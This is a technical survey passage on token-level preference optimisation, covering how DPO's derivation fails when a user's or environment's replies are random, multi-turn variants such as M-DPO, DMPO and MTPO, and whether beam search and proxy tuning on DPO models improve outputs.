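ShiQ, Q♯ and GN-IVO all need a numerical reward for each response, but Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), introduced in *TokenRatio* (2026), uses preference pairs as DPO does. It defines a Bradley–Terry model at each step of a response, which gives the probability that one next token is better than another, given the prefixes before them. At each step, its loss uses a Bregman divergence to penalise the difference between the ratio implied by the preference data and the ratio implied by the model. Bregman divergences are a family of measures of mismatch that includes squared error, and one choice from the family gives a logistic loss like DPO's.

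*TokenRatio* is motivated by the objection that earlier token-level methods typically split a preference between whole responses across the tokens and leave optimality at each prefix implicit. This objection is weak if comparisons link all responses, because the DPO minimiser is then optimal at every prefix. It is stronger for ordinary datasets, where most prefixes have no comparison of their own.

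TBPO has two versions. TBPO-Q also learns a small function that estimates a baseline for each prefix, while TBPO-A avoids the need for a baseline by normalising the advantages. The baseline matters because two responses usually have different prefixes after they diverge, so their soft values no longer cancel at a single step. The paper proves that matching the ratios recovers the optimal policy if the model is flexible enough. It reports better alignment quality, more stable training and more varied output than DPO-style baselines. The two versions performed almost identically with Mistral 7B, averaging 60.95 and 60.73 over six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

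The proof depends on the token-level Bradley–Terry model, a stronger assumption than DPO's because labellers compared complete responses, not individual tokens. A token-level loss also cannot supply comparisons that are missing from the data. If labellers only compare aa with ab, both responses begin with a, so the labellers' choices don't show whether a response should begin with a or b.

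## What happens when the next state is not determined by the token?

When a language model writes a response on its own, each token determines the next prefix. In a conversation or an agent task, the next state can also include text from outside the model, such as a user's answer to a question or the page a website returns after the agent clicks a link. That text can vary even when the model's tokens are the same, so the tokens no longer determine the next state. The DPO derivation fails in this case, although part of the theory behind it still holds.

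### The step that needs deterministic text

If the next state is random, the Bellman equation for Q* contains an average over the possible next states:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V*(s′)].

The formulas for V* and π* stay the same, because the model still chooses its own tokens in the same way. The log ratio of the optimal policy is therefore still a soft advantage:

β log [π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + E[V*(s′)] − V*(s).

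The trouble starts when we add up the rewards of a whole conversation. Each step adds V*(s_t), the value of a state that occurred, and subtracts E[V*(s_{t+1})], the average value of the states that could have come next. In plain text these are values of the same states, and they cancel. With random replies, something remains:

total reward = V*(start) + Σ_t β log [π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] + Σ_t ( V*(s_{t+1}) − E[V*(s_{t+1})] ).

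The last sum is the transition residual, which Xiong and colleagues derive as "term (C)" in their turn-by-turn version of the recursion. Each term compares the value of the state that occurred with the average value of the states that could have occurred, so the residual measures luck. Tokens inside a turn add nothing to it. If the model takes six turns, the residual has only five terms.

V*(start) cancels between two responses to the same prompt, but their residuals generally do not, and the DPO loss leaves them out.

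Xiong and colleagues also bound the size of the residual. With probability at least 0.9,

|residual| ≤ 4 √(Σ_h σ_h²),

where σ_h² is the variance of the next state's soft value, given the history and the model's turn. If we treat these variances as fixed, the bound follows from Chebyshev's inequality, since a quantity with mean zero is more than four standard deviations from zero at most 1/16 of the time. Suppose each of five replies moves the soft value by a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard deviation of the residual is then 0.67 and the bound is 2.7, which is large on a scale where a reward difference of 1 means a 73% preference.

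The variance in the bound is the variance of the next state's value, so the wording of a user's reply matters only through its effect on that value. If all the ways a user might say yes lead to states with the same value, the residual is zero.

### A gamble against a sure thing

Suppose a user sends a vague request. Token A begins a clarifying question and token B begins a direct answer. After A, the user is equally likely to supply the missing detail, for a reward of +2, or give up, for a reward of −2. B always earns 0.5. The reference model picks each token half the time, and β = 1.

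A's average reward is 0, so Q* is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. Then

V*(start) = ln(0.5 × e^0 + 0.5 × e^0.5) = ln 1.324 ≈ 0.281,

π*(A) = 0.5 × e^0 / 1.324 ≈ 0.378.

The optimal policy asks the question 38% of the time. In the lucky conversation, the state after the user's reply is worth 2, compared with an average of 0, so the residual is 2. The starting state's value is 0.281 and the log ratio for A is −0.281. Adding these to the residual gives the total reward of 2. Without the residual, the sum would be 0 for both outcomes.

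Now apply the whole-response formula to finished conversations, multiplying the probability of each one by exp(reward):

| Conversation | Reference probability | exp(reward) | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, user replies | 0.25 | 7.389 | 1.847 | 0.683 |
| A, user gives up | 0.25 | 0.135 | 0.034 | 0.013 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.824 | 0.305 |

This gives A a probability of about 70%, because the exponential puts so much weight on the lucky conversation that A looks like the better choice. The reweighted distribution also has the user replying helpfully in 98% of the conversations that start with A. No policy can bring this about, because the user decides how to reply. Levine's filter on finished outputs would also give A 70%.

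DPO gives a third answer, which is to pick A about 45% of the time. Suppose labellers compare a finished A conversation with a finished B conversation. They prefer the lucky A with probability σ(2 − 0.5) = 0.818 and the unlucky A with probability σ(−2 − 0.5) = 0.076, so A wins 44.7% of the comparisons on average. The model's log ratio for A is the same whether A turns out lucky or unlucky, because the model made the same choice. The loss is therefore lowest when σ(log [π(A)/π(B)]) = 0.447, and the left side is just π(A).

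| Policy | Probability of A | Average reward | KL penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Optimal policy | 0.378 | 0.311 | 0.030 | 0.281 |
| DPO on A-versus-B pairs | 0.447 | 0.277 | 0.006 | 0.271 |
| Reweighted conversations | 0.695 | 0.152 | 0.078 | 0.074 |

Good and bad luck are equally likely here, but their effects do not average out because the logistic function is curved. The log ratios of π* would predict a 0.378 chance that labellers prefer A. Good luck raises that chance by 0.440, and bad luck lowers it by 0.302. More data would not remove the resulting bias.

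DPO loses little in this example, but it can lose more when the rewards are skewed. Suppose A earns 1 nine times out of ten and −10 otherwise, while B always earns 0. A's average is −0.1, so the optimal policy picks it 47.5% of the time. Preference labels depend on how often A does worse than B, but only weakly on how much worse. Labellers prefer A with probability 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.658, so DPO picks the worse option 66% of the time.

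Methods that estimate soft values from finished outputs face the same problem. With β = 0.1, Q♯ gives a token with a 1% chance of success a factor of 221. That factor is right if the model can steer towards the successful 1% with its later tokens. If success depends entirely on a random reply, the right factor is exp(0.01/0.1), or about 1.1.

### Which uses of DPO meet the condition

A single response meets it exactly. The model does sample its tokens at random, but this randomness belongs to the policy.

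When a model writes code and reads the output, its tokens usually still determine the next state. Xiong and colleagues point out that in most mathematical problem solving with tools, the code and the history determine what the interpreter returns. The residual is then zero and DPO is exact, provided that the loss counts only the model's own tokens. Programs that draw random numbers, read the clock or fetch live data are exceptions.

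Masking means leaving the tool's tokens out of the loss. Without it, the loss counts the interpreter's output as the model's choice. Suppose a pair requires the log ratios of two solutions to differ by 1. The model could produce the whole difference by getting better at predicting the interpreter's output in the preferred solution, without changing the code it writes. That would be useless in practice, because the interpreter supplies those tokens.

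When a person or another model replies, the model's token does not determine the next state. Xiong and colleagues say that their loss is biased for such conversations and cannot lead to the optimal policy. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, make the same distinction between token-level DPO and true multi-turn methods, which must handle text the model does not control.

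Masking does not solve this problem. The probability of a conversation is the product of the model's probabilities and the environment's. The environment's factors are the same for the tuned model and the reference, so they cancel in the log ratio and leave the masked loss. Xiong and colleagues show that this cancellation gives the same formula as their derivation, but that the formula is only valid for deterministic transitions. In the A-or-B example, the factor of 0.5 for the user's reply cancels, but DPO still picks A 45% of the time.

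In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues nevertheless called extending DPO to trees of multi-turn conversations a promising direction. They also wrote that their derivations indicate that DPO on an agent's full trajectories, such as a web-browsing session that a user rates at the end, could learn optimal exploration. But the only transition in their decision process appends the model's token to the prefix. Their result therefore covers an agent whose environment always responds the same way to the same actions, and it doesn't cover conversations with people.

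### Images and mixed systems

Rafailov and colleagues' extension to image generation is better justified. A diffusion model starts from random noise and produces an image by removing the noise in a fixed number of steps. They define the state as the prompt, the current image and the number of steps left, and the action as the next, less noisy image. The policy is random because the model samples that image, but the transitions are deterministic because the sampled image determines the next state. The soft values therefore cancel as they do for text.

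Rewards and soft Q-functions still correspond one to one, which can be proved by working backward from the finished image. However, the soft value becomes an integral over all possible next images, and the model has no softmax that would compute it exactly.

"From r to Q*: Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function" also suggests using DPO to train a whole pipeline, in which a language model rewrites the user's request and a diffusion model draws the picture. For example, a user asks for a Minotaur in the streets of New York. The language model describes a creature with a man's body and a bull's head, but the diffusion model draws a bull. If DPO trains both models together, every random choice belongs to the policy and the derivation applies. If it trains only the language model, the diffusion model becomes part of the environment. The same description could then lead to a good or a bad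 picture, so the residual returns.

### Loops are a separate issue

The proof that rewards and soft Q-functions correspond one to one also requires that the process never return to an earlier state. A process can meet this requirement without having deterministic transitions, and vice versa.

| | Never repeats a state | Can repeat a state |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Writing one response | Moving around a maze |
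| Random | Talking with a person | Walking on a slippery floor |

A conversation never repeats a state, because its history keeps growing. If we know the probabilities of the replies, its Q-functions and rewards still correspond one to one, since r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − E[V*(s′)]. However, the cancellation that DPO needs fails.

In the maze, the state is a position, so walking left and then right returns to the same state. The proof of the correspondence then no longer works without a discount. But if the soft values are finite, they still cancel along any path from a shared start to an exit, because each step ends where the next one begins.

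### Multi-turn DPO

Xiong and colleagues tested the masked loss, which they call multi-turn DPO (M-DPO), on grade-school math problems from GSM8K and harder problems from MATH. The models could run Python code for up to six rounds. For each training problem, the researchers sampled 30 solutions, checked the final answers, and paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. They repeated this for three training rounds with new problems. For comparison, they ran ordinary DPO in rounds without masking the interpreter's messages.

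| Starting model | Test | Before DPO | DPO without masking | M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | GSM8K | 77.5% | 81.7% | 83.9% |
| | MATH | 46.1% | 48.9% | 51.2% |
| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | GSM8K | 77.3% | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| | MATH | 46.4% | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | GSM8K | 77.8% | 79.8% | 82.3% |
| | MATH | 42.7% | 45.1% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | GSM8K | 84.1% | 85.2% | 86.3% |
| | MATH | 51.0% | 53.1% | 54.5% |

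Masking helped in all eight comparisons, by between 1.1 and 2.5 percentage points. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so each score has a sampling error of about one point, and eight gains are more convincing than one. Xiong and colleagues explain that badly written code can produce long, strange error messages, and that learning to predict them harms the model's reasoning. They had also masked these messages during supervised fine-tuning, so the reference model had not been trained to predict them either.

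The choice of reference model mattered more than masking. With the first Gemma model, M-DPO reached 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH when each round used the previous round's model as its reference, compared with 79.9% and 48.0% when the reference stayed fixed. Only the fixed reference matches the KL-penalised objective in the derivation. Updating the reference lets the model move further from its starting point with every round, which Xiong and colleagues describe as optimising the reward without a penalty.

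These experiments support masking, but they are no test of the residual, since the interpreter's replies were deterministic.

### Correcting for luck

When replies are random, Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network on the Bellman equations, estimating the residual by sampling, and adding it to the loss as a margin. They leave this to future work and note that it would make direct preference methods less distinct from conventional reinforcement learning.

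The A-or-B example shows that the idea works if the values are exact. The residual is 2 in the lucky conversation and −2 in the unlucky one, so the model's log [π(A)/π(B)], which we can call h, must satisfy

σ(h + 2) = 0.818 and σ(h − 2) = 0.076.

Both equations give h = −0.5, so the optimal probability of A is σ(−0.5) = 0.378. If the value network underestimated the residuals by half, the margins would be 1 and −1, and the loss would be lowest at a probability of about 0.43, which removes only a fifth of the bias. The residual estimates therefore have to be accurate, and making them requires several replies to the same turn, which are easier to get from a simulated user than from a real one.

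Another fix is to change what labellers judge. If they compared soft advantages, as contrastive preference learning assumes, they would prefer A to B with probability 0.378 whatever the user replied, and the DPO loss would recover the optimal policy. But people who read a finished conversation probably cannot ignore how it ended.

Lang and colleagues explain that raters who judge a turn before the user replies can miss its long-term effects. When a chatbot lacks information, asking for details may be better than answering, but a rater can't tell without seeing how the conversation continues. Labels on whole conversations reflect these effects, but they also reflect luck.

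### Penalising where the agent goes

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the penalty instead. Their method, DMPO, compares the occupancy measures of the tuned and reference policies. An occupancy measure d(s, a) describes how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with less weight on later steps. An agent trained to copy an expert may act almost at random in states the expert never visited, and its errors then accumulate. Shi and colleagues argue that constraining which states the agent visits encourages it to return to familiar ones.

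They give the solution of the new objective as

d*(s, a) = d_ref(s, a) exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z.

Unlike the normaliser at each prefix in the usual policy formula, Z is one number for all states. To cancel it between conversations of different lengths, they assume that labellers compare discounted averages of the rewards instead of totals. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio d/d_ref, which leaves DPO's log ratios with a weight on each turn:

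φ(t, T) = γ^t (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T).

For five turns and γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16, so early decisions count most.

The flaw is that no policy can produce certain occupancy measures. In the A-or-B example, A leads to each outcome half the time under every policy, but the formula makes the good outcome far more common. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the transitions impose this constraint. They write that in general no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in changing multi-turn environments, and present DMPO as a good approximation. In the A-or-B example the model makes only one choice, so the weight is 1 and DMPO gives the same 45% as DPO.

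They also say that DPO is unsuited to multi-turn tasks because the normaliser depends on the state and can't cancel. This is too strong, because if transitions are deterministic and there is no discount, the normalisers are soft values and do cancel.

Shi and colleagues compared the two losses on a simulated shopping site (WebShop), text-based science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). For the results in the table, some of the rejected trajectories contained repeated actions or meaningless words. The scores are average rewards between 0 and 1 over three random seeds. "New tasks" are kinds of task that did not appear in training.

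| Task | Llama-2 7B, DPO | Llama-2 7B, DMPO | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, usually by a small amount. Its advantage was clearest in an experiment that lengthened the rejected trajectories, where DPO's performance fell quickly and DMPO's held up. This suggests that the weights and the length normalisation produce the gains. None of the experiments varied the environment's randomness, so they don't show whether DMPO handles random replies better.

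Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, use the same kind of penalty and do account for the constraint. Maximising the objective subject to the transitions introduces one multiplier ν(s) for each state, which acts much like a soft value. The solution then satisfies

β log [d*(s, a)/d_ref(s, a)] = r(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s) − β.

DMPO's formula lacks the two ν terms. If transitions are deterministic, these terms cancel along a trajectory, and Nika and colleagues obtain a loss with the same form as DPO's, but with discounted log ratios of occupancy measures in place of the policy's log ratios. With random transitions, the difference between ν(s′) and its average would remain, so the new penalty would not remove the residual. They restrict their loss to deterministic processes and leave more general ones open. Their analysis is theoretical,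 with no experiments.

### Averaging over the replies

A method that interacts with the environment can avoid the residual, because it samples replies as often as they really occur. Lang and colleagues developed one such method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), which trains a Q-function to predict how often a finished conversation will beat one from a comparison policy, minus the KL penalties along the way, averaged over the other party's replies. They prove that MTPO converges to a policy that no other policy beats, once the KL penalty is counted, provided the algorithm can store a separate policy for every state.

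This solves a slightly different problem, because a policy that wins most comparisons need not have the highest average reward. In the lopsided example, A beats B 66% of the time, so a method that maximises wins would favour A despite its occasional reward of −10. RLHF does better there if the Bradley–Terry model is right. Its reward model scores the finished conversation, including the user's reply, so it can give the lucky outcome 1 and the unlucky one −10. Reinforcement learning then averages those scores over real replies. DPO has only the log ratio of A to represent both outcomes. Lang and colleagues also derive a multi-turn version of RLHF and prove that it converges to the best policy for the learned reward.

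In the first experiment, a T5 language model was trained to teach a student simulated by prompting Google's Gemini model. Conversations were compared using a written set of principles for effective learning. MTPO still outperformed multi-turn RLHF, and both outperformed methods that treat each turn separately. In a second task, where the model plays a car dealer trying to get the highest price, MTPO learned only from preferences and did about as well as reinforcement learning with access to the actual rewards.

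## Does the derivation show that beam search on a DPO model should help?

Rafailov and colleagues used the cancellation of soft values along a response to show that searching for a high-probability response from a DPO model is equivalent to searching for one with a high reward, adjusted for the reference model. They also reported that beam search improved a DPO model's summaries. The equivalence is correct, but it does not imply that search will produce better responses, since a response can be likely either because its reward is high or because the reference model already gave it a high probability.

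### How beam search works

A model usually generates text by sampling, drawing each token at random according to its probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, but it can miss the most likely response. Suppose a model starts with X with probability 0.6 and with Y with probability 0.4. After X, it is equally likely to continue in two ways, so each response that starts with X has probability 0.3. After Y, one continuation has probability 0.9, which gives a response with probability 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with X, so it misses this more likely response.

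Beam search keeps k partial responses, called beams. At each step it extends every beam with the plausible next tokens and keeps the k extensions with the highest total log-probability. Greedy decoding is the case k = 1. With k = 2, the search would keep both X and Y and find the response with probability 0.36. A larger k makes the search less likely to discard a prefix of the best response, but doesn't rule this out.

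### Why likelihood search is also a reward search

Other search methods train a separate value network to judge unfinished text. Suppose such a method looks K tokens ahead from the prompt s₀ and has the exact soft value. It would choose the tokens that maximise

Σ_t [ r(s_t, a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t|s_t) ] + V*(s_K),

where the sum runs over the K tokens. The advantage identity lets us replace each bracket with β log π*(a_t|s_t) + V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t+1}). The intermediate values cancel, the −V*(s_K) left at the end cancels the V*(s_K) in the objective, and what remains is

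V*(s₀) + Σ_t β log π*(a_t|s_t).

Rafailov and colleagues print −V*(s₀), but the sign should be positive. In the two-token example, the objective for the first token a is 0 + ln 0.5 + ln 2.5 = 0.223, and the formula with a positive sign gives 0.560 + ln(5/7) = 0.223. The error doesn't change which candidate wins, because every candidate starts from the same prompt and so has the same constant.

If a model really is π*, its log-probabilities already include the soft value of each prefix, and beam search can discard unpromising prefixes without a value network. Rafailov and colleagues describe this search as a one-line change to the code.

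### What the search finds

For a finished response y, the search maximises r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y|x). A policy that always writes y has this same penalised score, because its KL penalty is −β log π_ref(y|x). A perfect likelihood search therefore finds the best response for a policy that always gives the same answer. By the formula above, that policy scores V*(s₀) + β log π*(y|x), which is never more than V*(s₀), the score of sampling from π*. In the two-token example, always writing aa scored 0, while the optimal policy scored 0.560.

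By the objective that DPO is derived from, then, searching is worse than sampling. A judge who compares responses doesn't count the KL penalty, so the search could still look better to the judge if it raised the reward. Whether it does depends on the reference model. Take β = 1 and two possible responses:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 0 | 2 |
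| Optimal probability | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Scaled log ratio | −0.49 | 1.51 |

Likelihood search returns A, which has a reward of 0. Sampling from the same policy gives an average reward of 0.90. A search that maximises the log ratio returns B, which has the highest reward, because the log ratio equals the reward minus a constant.

Likelihood search would switch to B if β were below 0.91, because the reward gap of 2 would then exceed β log 9. A small β does not remove the problem for longer text, because the reference probabilities of whole responses can differ by a factor much larger than 9. If the reference model makes one summary e³⁰ times as likely as another, this outweighs a reward difference of up to 3 even with β = 0.1.

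Any model is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the equivalence holds even for a badly trained model. People will prefer the result of a search only if the implicit reward matches their judgement, including on unusual responses that a search can find but sampling would rarely produce.

### The 2024 experiment

Rafailov and colleagues tested beam search, again with the Pythia model and the Reddit summaries, at three values of β. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the ones that labellers had preferred. With 5 beams, the win rate was 10 to 15% higher than with a single beam. They consider this comparable to the gains from controlled decoding, which needs a trained value function. With more than 5 beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher.

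If those percentages are percentage points, the gain is probably real, since a win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points. Its cause is less clear, because Rafailov and colleagues report no beam search on the reference model, which is the natural control. The reference model's log ratio to itself is zero everywhere, so beam search on it maximises likelihood with no learned reward. If 5 beams improved the reference model's summaries by the same amount, the gain would come from the decoding method rather than from DPO training.

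They interpret the longer summaries as reward over-optimisation, in which a strong search finds responses that exploit flaws in the learned reward. This would fit their view of beam search as a search over that reward. They also cite V-STaR, in which one model proposes several chains of reasoning and a verifier trained with DPO ranks them by likelihood, and suggest that taking the candidates from a separate model helps prevent such exploitation.

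However, the growth in length is odd for a likelihood search. A token's log-probability is never positive, so an extra token can't raise the total. An exact search should favour short responses unless the extra tokens are almost certain, as they can be when text repeats itself. Many beam-search programs divide the total by the length of the response, which removes this bias but also breaks the equivalence with reward search. Rafailov and colleagues do not say whether their program did this.

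### Beam search can fail without preference tuning

Wide beams can also harm models that have no learned preference reward to exploit. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, review several earlier studies in which text improved as it became more probable, but only up to a point, and then got worse. One of those studies placed the turning point near the entropy of human writing, the average amount of information in human-written text.

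*Supervised Optimism Correction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with 5-beam search on maths problems, using Qwen models with no preference tuning. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Qwen model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, 5 beams | MATH-500, greedy | MATH-500, 5 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 48.7 | 56.1 | 23.6 | 25.6 |
| 3B base | 77.0 | 51.5 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
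| 7B base | 85.3 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 8.8 |
| 7B fine-tuned on solutions | 87.3 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 41.4 |
| 7B fine-tuned with their extra loss | 86.7 | 87.9 | 53.4 | 60.4 |

Beam search helped the smallest model but hurt the largest, which fell from 273 to 44 correct answers on the 500 MATH problems. A drop in quality under beam search is therefore weak evidence that the search has exploited a preference reward.

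Zhang and colleagues explain the failures with the same token-level theory. They replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus and assume that the reward comes only at the end. The summed log-probability of a partial response then equals Q(s_T, a_T) − V(s₀), where a_T is its latest token. All the candidates share V(s₀), so beam search ranks them by the Q-value of the latest token. Fine-tuning covers only some prefixes, and at the others the model's Q-values may be too high. Because the search keeps the highest values at each token, it tends to keep the overestimates. For example, if ten equally good candidates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average.

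This mechanism could also explain the DPO model's falling win rates, since its implicit reward is probably least accurate on text unlike its training pairs. But the explanation relies on the strong assumption that a fine-tuned model's logits satisfy the Bellman equation with no intermediate rewards, which supervised fine-tuning does not enforce.

To correct the overestimates, Zhang and colleagues add a term to the fine-tuning loss that raises V, the log-sum-exp of the logits, at prefixes from the training solutions. Its gradient raises each logit in proportion to the token's current probability, so likely tokens gain the most and the model becomes more confident. This extra confidence may explain the better results, whether or not the values are more accurate.

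With beam search, the extra loss raised the fine-tuned 7B model's accuracy by 33.2 points on GSM8K and 19.0 points on MATH-500. Most of this gain only recovers accuracy that the model lost under beam search. Beam search with the extra loss beat greedy decoding on the ordinary fine-tuned model by 0.6 and 4.4 points. On a third test, of questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, it scored 51.4%, against 51.9% for greedy decoding on the ordinary model.

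### The trade-off between reward and prior probability

The optimal policy's log-probability has two parts that depend on the response:

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

Tan and colleagues studied how the two parts vary together in text from a tuned model. For a large collection of texts sampled from π*, the average of log π* is close to minus the policy's entropy, which is a constant. The average log-probability under the reference model, which they call the prior, plus the average of r/β must then also be close to a constant, so if one is higher, the other must be lower.

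In the A-and-B example above, the average prior log-probability is −1.096 and the average reward is 0.902, which add up to −0.194, or log Z minus the entropy. The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds, because in a large sample from a fixed policy each average settles near its own fixed value, so neither can rise much at the other's expense. Changing how the model samples gives more interesting evidence.

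Tan and colleagues drew two responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a version of Llama 2 7B trained with RLHF, under each of 25 sampling schemes. The schemes combined five ways of excluding unlikely tokens with five temperatures. Lower temperatures favour likely tokens more strongly, and a temperature of zero is greedy decoding. They scored the responses with the prior and the reward model from the model's training, then resampled each scheme's responses to build many collections. Across these collections, the correlation between average prior log-probability and average reward was −0.93. Higher temperatures gave text that was less likely under the prior and had higher rewards. At a temperature of 1, every scheme that excluded unlikely tokens earned a lower average reward than plain sampling did.

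Likelihood search favours likely tokens even more strongly than a low temperature does, so these results suggest that it would lower the reward for this model. In the A-and-B example with β = 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 also reduces the average reward, from 0.90 to 0.81. With β = 0.5, however, the same change raises it from 1.72 to 1.95, because the reward outweighs the reference probabilities. A DPO model trained with a small β could therefore gain from likelihood search while another model loses.

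Tan and colleagues found a positive rank correlation of 0.38 between the prior probability and reward of individual responses. This does not contradict the negative correlation between collections, because the sampling schemes differ in ways that comparisons of single responses don't capture. The 0.38 figure also pools responses to different prompts, whereas a search chooses between responses to the same prompt.

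### Searching with the log ratio

The sum of a response's log ratios leaves out the reference term that caused likelihood search to go wrong in the A-and-B example. Under an outcome-only reward, the sum also ranks prefixes by their soft value, as in GN-IVO. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) computes this sum from two small models, one tuned to preferences and the other its untuned reference, and uses it to guide a large model.

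Maximising the log ratio alone could lead to strange text, since nothing keeps the search close to ordinary language. Zhou and colleagues therefore draw all the candidates from the large model, which stays frozen. At each step, the large model samples K continuations of L tokens for each of W partial responses, and the search keeps the W candidates with the highest log ratios under the small pair. When all the responses are finished, it returns the one with the highest log ratio. If W is 1 and L is unlimited, this is best-of-N sampling, which generates N complete responses and picks the best. Because the small models only score text, the large model can have a different vocabulary or be available only through an API.

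Their main test used two public pairs of 7-billion-parameter models to guide larger or stronger models on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4-turbo judged each answer against one of its own, and the table gives the win rates in percent, corrected for length. The two right-hand columns use the Zephyr pair, whose tuned model has a win rate of only 13.2% by itself.

| Large model | Sampling | Beam search on its own likelihood | Best-of-N by log ratio | Weak-to-strong search |
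|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.1 | 10.2 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.2 | 16.0 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 21.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | not run | 19.6 | 20.1 |

Beam search on the large models' own likelihood made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rewards implied by these models do not match GPT-4-turbo's preferences well. Another possible reason is that likelihood search includes the reference term, which log-ratio search leaves out. Their experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the log ratios came from a different pair of models.

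Comparing weak-to-strong search with best-of-N tests the theory better, because both use the same log ratios and sample equally many candidates. Best-of-N scores only finished responses, while weak-to-strong search also discards candidates midway, which should help if the partial sums estimate soft values. The differences range from 0.5 to 3.5 points, and most are small relative to a sampling error of one or two points, but weak-to-strong search scored higher in all ten comparisons across the two guiding pairs.

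The partial sums still seem to be noisy estimates. In another test, Zhou and colleagues used tuned and untuned copies of the smallest GPT-2 to guide larger models. Short chunks worked best for writing positive film reviews, but chunks of intermediate length worked best for summaries. If the partial sums were exact values, judging prefixes more often by using shorter chunks should not make the summaries worse.

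In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) also use a DPO model's implicit reward to discard weak candidates midway through generation. They report win rates of about 60% against best-of-N with equal computation on several datasets, and 65% on TutorEval, a test of AI tutoring. They found that the scores ordinary reward models give to partial responses predict the final score poorly, because these models are trained only on complete responses. Their best results came from a weighted sum of the log ratios, although in the derivation the unweighted sum equals the difference in soft value.

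### Proxy tuning

The log ratio of a small pair can also change a large model's probabilities directly, one token at a time, without any search. This technique is known as proxy tuning or emulated fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues write the steered model as

π(a|s) ∝ π_base(a|s) (π_proxy(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))^β,

where π_base is the large model, π_proxy the small tuned model and π_ref its reference. They then replace the ratio term with exp(β(Q* − V*)). This does not follow from their own identity. Since β log(π_proxy/π_ref) = A* at the optimum, the ratio equals exp(A*/β), and raising it to the power β gives exp(A*). The exponent that matches the optimal policy's formula is 1:

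| Exponent on the ratio | Factor on the large model's probability | Factor when β = 0.1 and A* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | exp(A*/β) | 148 |
| β | exp(A*) | 1.65 |
| 1/β | exp(A*/β²) | 5 × 10²¹ |

Zhou and colleagues write the exponent as 1/β, but they train the small GPT-2 with a β of 0.1 and then choose a separate β for the steering, from values between 1/4 and 4. In practice the exponent sets how strongly the small pair steers the large model, so it's clearer to give it its own symbol.

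Rafailov and colleagues are right that the small pair acts as an advantage function, or critic, but it is the advantage for the small reference model, and a large model may finish a response differently. In the two-token example, suppose the large model follows a first a with another a 90% of the time, and the small reference model does so 50% of the time. The large model's optimal policy would choose a first 78.7% of the time. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the small pair's ratios gives 71.4%, because the small pair underestimates how often the large model will complete aa. At the second token the two methods agree, since no later tokens remain. Steering the large model with these ratios gives a penalised score of 0.840, compared with an optimum of 0.854.

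Zhou and colleagues tested this kind of steering. On film reviews, it beat weak-to-strong search for the two larger GPT-2 models once they had chosen the best exponent. On AlpacaEval, it could run only on the Llama-2 models because it requires a shared vocabulary. There, the best of four exponents raised the win rate over ordinary sampling by at most 0.4 points.

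## Does the derivation explain why chosen responses become less likely?

The DPO loss falls as the log-probability of the preferred, or chosen, response rises relative to that of the rejected response. In practice, training often makes both responses less likely, with the probability of the rejected one falling faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called this "likelihood displacement" and listed six papers from the same year that had observed it. *3D-Properties* (2024) describes a typical pattern in which chosen responses first become more likely, then lose probability to responses that appear in none of the preference pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen responses also become less likely on test data.

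Rafailov and colleagues (2024) argue that the probability of chosen responses should fall, and claim to be the first to explain this mathematically. Their identity is correct, and the optimal policy does predict a fall at the values of β that developers normally use. But the identity would hold for almost any change to the model, including changes that ruin it.

### The KL argument
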